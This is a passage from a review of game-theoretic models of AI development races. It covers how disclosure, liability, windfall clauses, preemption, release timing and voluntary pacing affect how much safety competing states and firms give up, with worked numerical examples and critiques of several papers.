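| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of disaster, equal states | Chance of disaster, one state 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 41% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% |
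| Unlimited (the better performer always wins) | 100% | 44% |

Higher decisiveness (*m*) makes a close race much more dangerous but has less effect on an unequal one. So when *m* is high, the harm from learning that a race is close can outweigh the benefit from learning that it is unequal. States that know only their own capability cannot adjust to the gap between them and their rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these states become safer only slowly as decisiveness falls.

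In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The threshold of 6 comes from this one example. With the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which correspond to unlimited decisiveness, give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether knowledge is public or private, so the disadvantage of public knowledge disappears again at that extreme. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the disadvantage remains, and the earlier table shows a 42 percent chance of disaster with public knowledge and 33 percent with private knowledge.

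Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when success is uncertain, and secrecy is better in the final stages. They admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest that states probably consider a race decisive if they expect fast and certain progress. But fast progress can also make a race less decisive, because a rival that is improving quickly may soon erase a small lead. Without an estimate of *m* for AI, a government cannot use the model to decide whether to publish what it knows about its own systems.

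### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with four Cold War cases. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US could not check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing how many missiles it had.

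The space race shows the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The US then hurried, failed in a test that December and launched its first satellite in January 1958.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival started a race in response. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is public knowledge that most states are far behind the nuclear powers, and few try to catch up.

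They also describe how the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the US tested the first bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

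These cases show that the effects are possible, but they are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The number of missiles a country builds does not measure how much safety it gave up, and states stay out of nuclear races for other reasons too, such as the threat of sanctions.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A competitor that comes second may still have a dangerous system, or may have had an accident along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the chance of disaster depends on the safety levels of both states. The race is more dangerous in this version because the loser is likely to be the weaker state, which takes less care, and because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

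When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level 45 percent lower if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than if only the winner's counts. The exception is when they would otherwise have chosen complete safety.

### Laggards that can wait

A state that is behind can also wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose knowledge grows over time and is always visible to both. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe.

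In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. The laggard's best version is new to it and therefore risky. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. In one example, this reduces the chance of disaster per deployment from 11 percent to 1 percent.

Catching up makes the race safer only if the trailing side would otherwise have risked deploying while behind. It takes that risk if enmity is high and its technology has a fair chance of working. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits, so catching up increases the danger by giving it a reason to deploy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to unsafe choices, but only in an exploratory analysis.

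The case for openness is weaker if a state that learns how its rival's system works can then copy it. Stafford and colleagues warn that copying could make a laggard strong enough to take safety risks it was previously too weak to take. They also expect a state with a temporary lead to take more risks to use it before others catch up.

They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with enmity at 0.3, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and they deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately.

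Suppose safety research lowers this chance from 21 to 16 percent. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if further research lowered the risk per deployment to 5 percent, the race would still end in disaster about 5 percent of the time, slightly more often than before the research began.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. As with the shared safety research described earlier, it does not happen if both sides are already taking the riskier course. Stafford and colleagues suggest researchers could sometimes wait to share safety work until it greatly reduces the risk, or could focus on making weaker versions safer so that states choose those instead.

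### Sharing the winner's prize

If teams cut safety because they mind losing, one remedy is to make losing less bad. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The winner gives away a share *τ* of its prize. Companies value the donations less than profits of their own, by an amount *g* between 0 and 1. At *g* = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at *g* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces the enmity that guides the companies' choices from *e* to

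*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τg*).

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.3, enmity was 0.6 and the chance of disaster was 50 percent. If *τ* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.33 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The prize is now worth 0.9 to the winner, but the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 because a disaster is much less likely. The laggard's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.54. A pledge of 56 percent would be enough for complete safety.

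Companies gain most from the clause when the race is dangerous. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to sign. If capabilities are public and the race is not yet safe, both companies can gain from some version of the clause whenever *g* is 0.5 or less. Bova and colleagues infer that companies which sign before they know who is ahead would rarely want to leave later. However, if two companies are exactly equal, only a pledge of the whole prize removes the reason to undercut.

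Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can leave the giving to others. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company with such a powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts. The model also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize. That is true of profits, but a state that fears domination by its rival would gain little from the rival's donations.

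### Is capability a single number?

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, each side's capability is a single number, and the lead is the difference between the two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a lead: the gap in capability, how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the leader could stop and still be ahead.

Suppose a leader scores 100 on some scale and gains 10 points a month, while a follower scores 70 and gains 5. The leader is 30 points ahead and passed the follower's current level three months ago, but it could stop for six months before the follower caught up. If the follower gained 15 points a month instead, the leader would still be 30 points ahead and would still have passed the follower's current level three months ago, but it could stop for only two months.

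A leader deciding how many months to spend on safety tests needs to know how long it could pause before the follower catches up. That depends on how fast the follower will improve, which capability test scores and release dates do not show. Two companies could therefore know each other's scores exactly and still disagree about whether the race is close.

Two equally capable teams can also differ in how much they know about safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate, so the follower could match the leader's capability and still run a more dangerous system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, any two teams that choose the same safety level are equally safe.

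Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that each added unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, and that states know how well safety research works. They acknowledge that both assumptions are restrictive. A state that dislikes risk would spend less on safety if it were unsure of the results.

### Is safety chosen only once?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can change course when they learn something new, as can the states in Stafford and colleagues' model. A leader that can spot a challenge in time to react does not need to cut safety in advance to guard against every possible one.

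The conditions of the race can also change. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep decisiveness fixed, although it rises in their own account of the atomic bomb. They also treat what states know as given, but states can reveal, hide or exaggerate their capabilities and spy on each other. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, so it changed the Soviet Union's own capability as well as what it knew about American capability.

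In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as Gan notes, hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to keep slowing down together. Even if rivals could see each other's capabilities perfectly, they might not know how much the other minds losing, though all of these models assume they do.

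## Why would competitors deploy a system before it is worth the risk?

A developer that can change course also has to decide when to stop testing and deploy. Waiting makes the system safer, but the first to deploy may take most of the prize. Economists call this a preemption game, because each side tries to move just before the other would. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes going first worth no more than going second, because each firm keeps moving its adoption date earlier until the advantage is gone.

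*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, adds a shared disaster to such a game. Its claim that a larger loss would not restrain the competitors is based on this version of the game.

### Moving just before the rival

In the preprint's model, two states race to deploy AGI. The chance of disaster, *d*, falls with the time, *t*, that they spend on safety research before deployment:

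*d* = *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *λ* is the speed at which they learn. Immediate deployment would certainly cause a disaster, and each month of research removes less risk than the month before. In the examples below, the risk halves every six months, so it is 50 percent after six months and 25 percent after a year.

The state that deploys first (the leader) pays the direct cost, *c*, and wins the prize, *V*, if its system is safe. The other state (the follower) pays nothing and wins nothing. A disaster costs each of them *H*, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are

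leader: (1 − *d*)*V* − *dH* − *c*

follower: −*dH*

Let *V* = 100, *c* = 10 and *H* = 300, and suppose both states plan to deploy after 18 months, when *d* is 12.5 percent. The leader can expect 40 and the follower −37.5, so each state would rather deploy a day early than come second. Each knows the other is thinking the same way, so it plans to deploy another day earlier, and the date keeps getting earlier.

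Before about month 13, even the leader expects a loss, but following is worse, so each state still tries to deploy first. After a year, for example, leading is worth −10 and following is worth −75. Leading remains better until competition has moved the deployment date to the end of the first month, when the chance of disaster is 90 percent and each state expects −270.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

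A state is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal:

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dH* − *c* = −*dH*

The expected loss from a disaster, *dH*, appears on both sides and cancels out. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *c*/(1 − *d*), which is 13 after a year of research, however severe the disaster would be.

The leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize, *V*, is above (*c* + *dH*)/(1 − *d*), which is 113 after a year. If *V* is between 13 and 113, the states deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. The preprint calls this range the "suicide region". If *H* doubles to 600, the top of the range rises to 213, while the bottom stays at 13.

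If the potential disaster is worse, deployment is not worth the risk for more values of the prize, but neither state becomes more or less willing to deploy. This widens the region in which the states deploy even though it is not worth the risk.

The preprint infers that a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that frightened both sides, would not end the race by itself. This is correct if the warning raises only their estimate of *H*. It could also raise their estimate of *d*, which does affect the decision, but in this example both states would still deploy at any *d* below 90 percent.

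### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The follower's payoff assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys at once. Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r*, and that otherwise neither deploys for now and both get 0. Waiting then avoids some of the risk, and the state deploys only if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *c* > (1 − *r*)*dH*

After a year, the left side is 65 and *dH* is 75, so a state deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 13 percent likely to deploy. The threshold rises to 57 percent if *H* is 600 and to 91 percent if *H* is 3,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once the rival's deployment is uncertain, and the states are again in an assurance game.

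The preprint contrasts its model with that of Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice of whether to start racing. The preprint's model assumes that the race has already begun and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Its result therefore describes what happens when each side is sure that the other will go ahead, but does not show that they must be sure.

The reasoning that moved the deployment date from month 18 to month 1 gives states some grounds for deploying early, but only if one can deploy before its rival has time to react. If each could see the other preparing and deploy at the same time, deploying a day early would gain little. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from preemption is small enough, both waiting until the later date is also an equilibrium.

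The preprint's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In its nuclear example, a state that does not strike first survives, so a more destructive war lowers only the payoff from striking and makes a first strike less attractive. But the state survives because its rival is assumed to hold back too. If the rival in the AGI race were also assumed to hold back, racing would become less attractive as the disaster grew.

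According to the preprint, reliable monitoring could restore caution for a time. A leader that knew its rival was far from deploying could weigh the risk of disaster as if it had no competitor. Near the end of the race, however, a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

The cancellation also requires an actor to lose the same amount whether it or its rival deploys. The two actors can lose different amounts from each other, so if one state lost 300 in a disaster and the other lost 100, each state's loss would still cancel out. It would not cancel if a state lost more when it deployed than when its rival did, for example because the disaster began in its own data centres.

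The harm from a disaster, *H*, also doesn't cancel out if one system is riskier than the other. In an extension of the model, each actor believes its own system is the safer one. If a state puts its own risk of disaster at 25 percent and its rival's at 35 percent, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 30 when *H* is 300 and by 60 when *H* is 600. In this case, the more harm an actor expects from a disaster, the more reason it has to deploy first. The preprint gives public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this thinking.

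The same formula gives an actor a reason to wait if it considers its own system riskier than its rival's. If its own risk is 50 percent and its rival's is 25 percent, leading is worth −110 and following is worth −75, so it waits.

### Making the deployer pay

The preprint's first remedy is a liability, *Z*, that falls only on the state that deploys. Because the follower doesn't pay *Z*, it doesn't cancel out, and a state now prefers to lead only if *V* exceeds (*c* + *dZ*)/(1 − *d*). The next table applies this to the example, with *V* at 100 and *H* at 300. The last column sums both states' payoffs, excluding the liability payment because somebody else receives it.

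| Liability if the system is unsafe | Deployment after | Chance of disaster | Combined expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 90% | −540 |
| 100 | 7 months | 45% | −225 |
| 300 (equal to *H*) | 13 months | 23% | −68 |
| 600 (twice *H*) | 18 months | 13% | 0 |

A liability equal to *H* is enough to stop a state from deploying at a loss to itself. The preprint recommends twice *H*, which stops a state from deploying at a loss to the two states combined. Normally, an actor that had to pay for the harm to others would weigh the full harm, because it already weighs its own. In this race, neither its own loss nor the other state's affects its decision, so the liability has to cover both.

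At twice *H*, the two states still only break even. If they waited two years, their combined expected value would be 46. The preprint gives thresholds for when deployment stops having a negative expected value, but leaves the best deployment date to future research.

The preprint acknowledges that no state or company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 100 halves the chance of disaster. There might also be nobody left to collect the money after a catastrophe. The preprint therefore proposes that developers deposit it in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

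That rule is stricter than the formula, in which the deployer pays only if its system is unsafe. After a year of research, stopping deployment would take a liability of 260 under the formula, but a deposit of 65 would be enough if the state was certain to lose it. The certificate would have to be trustworthy, and some authority would have to make the developer pay the deposit. A government can make a company pay, but the actors in the model are states, and the preprint does not identify who could make them pay.

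### Sharing the prize

The second remedy is to give the follower a share, *S*, of the prize, for example through the windfall clause described earlier. A state then prefers to lead only if (1 − 2*S*)(1 − *d*)*V* exceeds *c*.

In the example without liability, a share of 25 percent delays deployment only from the first month to the end of the second. A share of 40 percent delays it to six months, and at 45 percent neither state wants to lead. Sharing has little effect until the shares are nearly equal, because the direct cost of 10 is small compared with the prize.

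When shares are nearly equal, each state would rather let the other bear the direct cost, even once the technology is safe. According to the preprint, too much delay is a smaller problem than too little, because the benefits of AGI would still be available later.

### Firms that can test before release

A company may have to pay for harm its product causes, while its competitors do not. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms in this position.

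Each firm can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A release shows whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the system causes a disaster, and the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. A private test catches an unsafe system with some probability and never flags a safe one. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other joins.

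Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period, each system has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, and the liability is 200. An early release is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 in the first period. If private tests catch every flaw, the firms would earn the most in total by waiting, because the tests would reveal everything that an early release would.

But a firm that releases early and keeps 90 percent of the market earns 90 instead of 50 in the second period if both systems are safe. If the two systems have the same flaws, both are safe 60 percent of the time, so the head start is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. This is more than 20, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each can then expect 20 over the two periods, compared with 30 if both waited.

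If both firms release early, they split the market and the liability, and each loses only 10 in the first period. So if a head start is worth between 10 and 20, a firm will release early if it expects its rival to, but not otherwise. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". The next table shows how the outcome depends on the early firm's market share and on whether the systems have the same flaws.

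| Early firm's later market share | Same flaws | Independent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 80% | Each does what it expects the other to do | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 90% | Both release early | Each does what it expects the other to do |

Firms are more likely to release early when their systems are similar. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, and a head start is worth most when both firms end up competing. Choi and colleagues expect AI systems to be similar because developers adapt many of them from a few foundation models.

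Firms can also release too late for their own good. Suppose both firms' systems have the same flaws, a firm that releases first keeps 60 percent of the market, the chance of a flaw is 45 percent, and private tests catch only three quarters of flaws. The two firms together would earn 20 by releasing early and about 16 by waiting. But a firm that waits while the other releases learns from that release whether its own system is safe, and can expect to earn 22. The firm that releases alone can expect −2, so neither releases early.

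This delay lowers the firms' profits, but Choi and colleagues find that society does best when both firms wait, provided that a disaster would be bad enough and later payoffs do not count for much more than early ones.

Unlike in the race between states, a larger loss restrains these firms, because only a firm that releases an unsafe system pays for the loss. If the liability in the first example were 300 instead of 200, both firms would wait even if a firm that released early kept 90 percent of the market.

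Choi and colleagues would set the liability at the harm to society divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain as much as the firms do, the liability for a disaster that causes 1,000 in harm would be 500. The liability is less than the full harm because the firms receive only part of the benefit.

This liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still gain by releasing its system first. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the advantage of an early release by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data so that systems become less alike. Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, if governments cannot change these conditions enough.

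The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system prevents further harm. This assumption fits a faulty product better than a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Customers who stay with the first product

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint labelled "not peer-reviewed" and "preliminary and incomplete", models two firms that bear none of the harm they cause. Quality keeps improving with development time, but at a slowing rate, and better systems do less harm. Firms wait only because a better product earns more, and they discount later income. The first to release keeps a share *α* of the market because customers and software developers find it costly to switch.

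Let *M*(*t*) be the present value of serving the whole market with a product released at time *t*, and let *T* be the date that a firm without competitors would choose. A firm is willing to release first from the date at which

*αM*(*t*) = (1 − *α*)*M*(*T*)

The left side is what the firm earns by leading now, and the right side is what it would earn by following at the best time. In Qi's main example, *α* is 70 percent and the first release comes at 0.38 units of time, when quality is 32 percent of its maximum. A firm without competitors would wait until 2.40. The best date for society is 2.64, when quality is 93 percent of its maximum. The early release does about 90 times as much harm as a release at 2.64.

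Most of the lost time therefore comes from the firms' fear of being second, and little from their indifference to harm. With the other numbers unchanged, raising the share *α* from 55 to 90 percent moves the time of the first release from 1.05 to 0.08.

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, and cites as evidence four frontier models that came out within about a week in November 2025. But in the equation, one firm releases at 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40. If both released at 0.38, each would get half the market, worth about 0.15, but either could earn 0.21 by waiting. The model therefore predicts releases far apart, so Qi's estimates of the harm to society, which assume two early releases, are probably too high.

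Qi prefers a minimum quality standard that no firm can meet before time 2.64. This prevents preemption because a firm cannot gain by finishing early. A tax equal to the harm would delay release only from time 0.38 to 0.78, since the first firm would still win the larger share. Qi compares the standard to the EU's AI Act, which requires assessments of high-risk systems before they go on sale. However, Qi notes that the EU has struggled to define its technical standards and that firms can release earlier elsewhere.

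Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period makes systems worse, because developers who must freeze a system when they submit it for review will submit it earlier to keep their place in the race. The preprint's equations do not support this. A waiting period of the same length for both firms reduces the value of leading and following by the same proportion, so the reduction cancels out, as the shared disaster does in the race between states. The firms would submit at the same date and quality as before, and the public would get the same system later. Qi acknowledges that the delay would make the system better if developers could keep improving it during the wait.

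## Can rivals slow down together without an outside enforcer?

Liability, deposits and quality standards all need an authority that can make developers comply. Without one, rivals will slow down only if each expects the others to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

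Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask when two firms would voluntarily stop developing a dangerous technology. In that model, a firm that stops cannot restart. In their later *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again at any time. The firms in both papers care only about profits, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

### Racing and pacing

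In the later, simpler model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard of disaster, *h*, while the frontier is above the threshold, and no hazard otherwise.

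A firm's profits grow by a proportion *α* for each unit of capability it gains and shrink by a proportion *β* for each unit its rival gains, where *α* is larger than *β*. Suppose a racing firm gains one unit a year, *α* is 0.30, *β* is 0.20, *g* is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 15 percent a year. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold at half speed, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk.

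If *h* is the same at any distance above the threshold, the two courses have these values, as multiples of current annual profit:

joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

joint racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*)

Joint pacing is worth 10 in the example. Joint racing is worth 12.5 if the hazard is 3 percent a year and 6.7 if it is 10 percent. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

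which is 5 percent a year here. The right side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing, and the left side is the risk that they avoid. The discount rate appears in both values and cancels out.

Firms that care only about profits can therefore accept a lot of danger. Both firms in the example would rather race than slow down at any hazard below 5 percent a year. A hazard of 5 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster over ten years.

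### When is pacing an equilibrium?

The comparison above shows which course the firms would choose jointly. But each firm sets its own speed, so Fudenberg and Koh also ask whether either firm would gain by departing from a strategy that both follow. They look for strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, and that remain best from any starting point, including when one firm is ahead.

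Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold, move along it once they reach it, and pause if they are somewhat above it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

If both firms are pacing on the threshold and one starts to race, its rival sees this at once and races too. The first firm therefore gains no lead and gets only the value of joint racing. So pacing on the threshold is an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing.

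If two firms are tied and one always races, the other cannot lower the danger by slowing down, because its rival still pushes the frontier forward. A firm that is ahead can avoid the hazard for a while by moving along the threshold, but this slows its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 percent a year in the example, and its rival catches up. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above 15 percent.

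| Hazard a year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

Between 5 and 15 percent, both firms prefer joint pacing but may still end up racing, as in an assurance game. One firm cannot fix this by slowing down first. In an example with other parameters, Fudenberg and Koh start one firm slightly ahead, on the threshold. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but the firm gains nothing in return, since the safe period ends when the rival catches up.

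Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, pacing is also easier for more patient firms, because the worst dangers of a race come later. The calculation then uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

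The "pacing only" result depends on requiring a strategy to make sense even when one firm is ahead. Always racing fails that requirement at a hazard of 20 percent, because a leader would slow down. But two tied firms that each expect the other to race whatever happens still have no reason to slow down. In the version of the model with hidden capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test that counts only gains measured from the start of the game, and under that test joint racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard.

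At low risk, they prove that no equilibrium of the kind described above has two tied firms pacing along the threshold forever. They also prove that tied firms on the threshold race in every equilibrium, even if their strategies can depend on the whole history of the game. This stronger result requires *r* + *h* to exceed (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*). In the example that bound is 1.3, so the firms would have to discount the future at more than 125 percent a year. The condition is easier to meet if a rival's progress does little damage to a firm's profits.

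### What else the firms might do

Firms may not start pacing if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because they would have to pause until safety caught up, going without growth while the danger continued. With a hazard of 10 percent, two tied firms in the example would pause for up to 3.2 years if they were less than 1.6 units above the threshold, but would race if they were further above it. An attempt to slow down is therefore more likely to succeed if it starts before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

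Firms that can threaten each other might also find an arrangement more profitable than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if *r* + *h* is below *α* and the hazard is between the two limits, the firms can take turns racing, with one pausing while the other races. Each accepts its rival's turn because it expects to profit from its own, and if either breaks the pattern, both race forever. The example meets both conditions at a hazard of 10 percent, so the firms can cooperate in a way that earns both of them more than pacing does but exposes everyone to disaster.

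The threat of racing forever, like the grim trigger in the RAND model, can also support ordinary pacing. As before, joint pacing must be worth at least as much as joint racing, and the hazard must never exceed the upper limit. Above that limit the threat is no longer credible, but a firm would want to pace anyway if its rival did.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

In the setup so far, a firm that speeds up gains nothing because its rival reacts immediately. But AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it.

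If a firm starts to race in secret, it now builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. With a lag of one year, the lead in the example is half a unit. The rival then races too but cannot go faster than the leader, so the lead lasts. From then on, the leader's profits are about 10 percent higher than if both had started racing together.

With a hazard of 10 percent, secret racing is worth 20 − 13.3*e*^(−0.05*L*). This is 6.7 with no lag and 7.3 with a lag of one year, while pacing is worth 10. Secret racing reaches 10 at a lag of 5.8 years, so pacing is an equilibrium at any shorter lag. If the hazard is only 6 percent, the longest lag that allows pacing falls to about one year. Below 5 percent, firms do not pace however short the lag is. From 15 percent upwards, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing would be no better than pacing even if the rival never noticed.

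Lags therefore do the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. In that case, firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track and report on their internal research, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest as a way to shorten the lag. The evaluator would not need the power to punish, because the rival's reaction already serves as punishment.

The model assumes that an undeployed system is harmless. The paper also cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If a hidden system can cause a disaster, a firm has less reason to race in secret, but if it does, its rival is exposed to a danger it can't yet see.

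### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning profits from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold.

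Developing for a little longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. If the rival's technology did not change, the firm should continue as long as the percentage growth in profits was higher than the chance of losing them over the same period.

In one example, each firm's profit is its share of a prize, set by a logistic contest function. The value of the prize to a firm grows by 30 percent for each unit of time the firm spends developing. If the firms are tied and one stops, the other's share also grows as it pulls ahead, initially at a rate of 50 percent per unit of time. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each unit. After 3.5 units, it reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains, and a firm whose rival has just stopped would then stop too.

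If the firms can see each other stop, the race does not go beyond that point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops knows its rival will see this and will have no reason to continue alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by itself, and both prefer that to continuing.

In every equilibrium, at least one firm develops for at least 1.9 units, by which point the hazard has reached 0.43. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop then, because it would already have most of the prize and little to gain from a bigger share. A firm with a more advanced rival has at least as much reason to continue.

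A race that ends is not necessarily safe. In the example, the chance of a disaster before development stops is 44 percent at the lower bound and 78 percent at the upper bound. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the upper bound.

### When rivals are slow to notice a stop

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, so it may carry on developing after the rival has stopped. In the pacing model, the problem was instead that a firm could speed up without its rival noticing.

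To isolate the effect of the delay, they use an example in which the hazard is 1 per unit of time, high enough that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. They set *α* at 0.5, *β* at 0.25 and the discount rate at 0.1. (The discount rate should be above *α* − *β* according to a condition in the paper, but the payoffs below are finite anyway.) As multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

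| What happens | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gets a payoff between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly its rival notices. If the rival takes more than 15 units of time to notice, on average, this payoff is below 1.18, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop at once.

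A delay of 15 is very long in this example, since about 94 percent of the time a disaster would come before the rival noticed. Stopping first is still as good as racing because racing forever makes disaster certain, and a 6 percent chance of a much better outcome is enough to compensate. With a lower hazard, the rival would have to notice sooner for stopping first to be as good as racing.

When the average delay is shorter than 15 units, every equilibrium in the example ends in a stop, unless a disaster happens first. But the second firm to stop keeps a small lead, so each firm prefers the other to stop first, and both may hold out for a while. The faster they can detect a stop, the smaller this lead is and the less time they waste.

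### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, even if the danger were clear. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational, with the payoffs above, or of a type that never stops. They define trust as the probability *p* that a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can both stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. At low trust, neither approach works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At medium trust, firms can stop together, but neither will stop first, so a race is also an equilibrium. At high trust, stopping first is worthwhile unless the rival is very unlikely to follow.

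Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also increases the temptation to break an agreement to stop on the same date. A firm can keep developing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of checking first.

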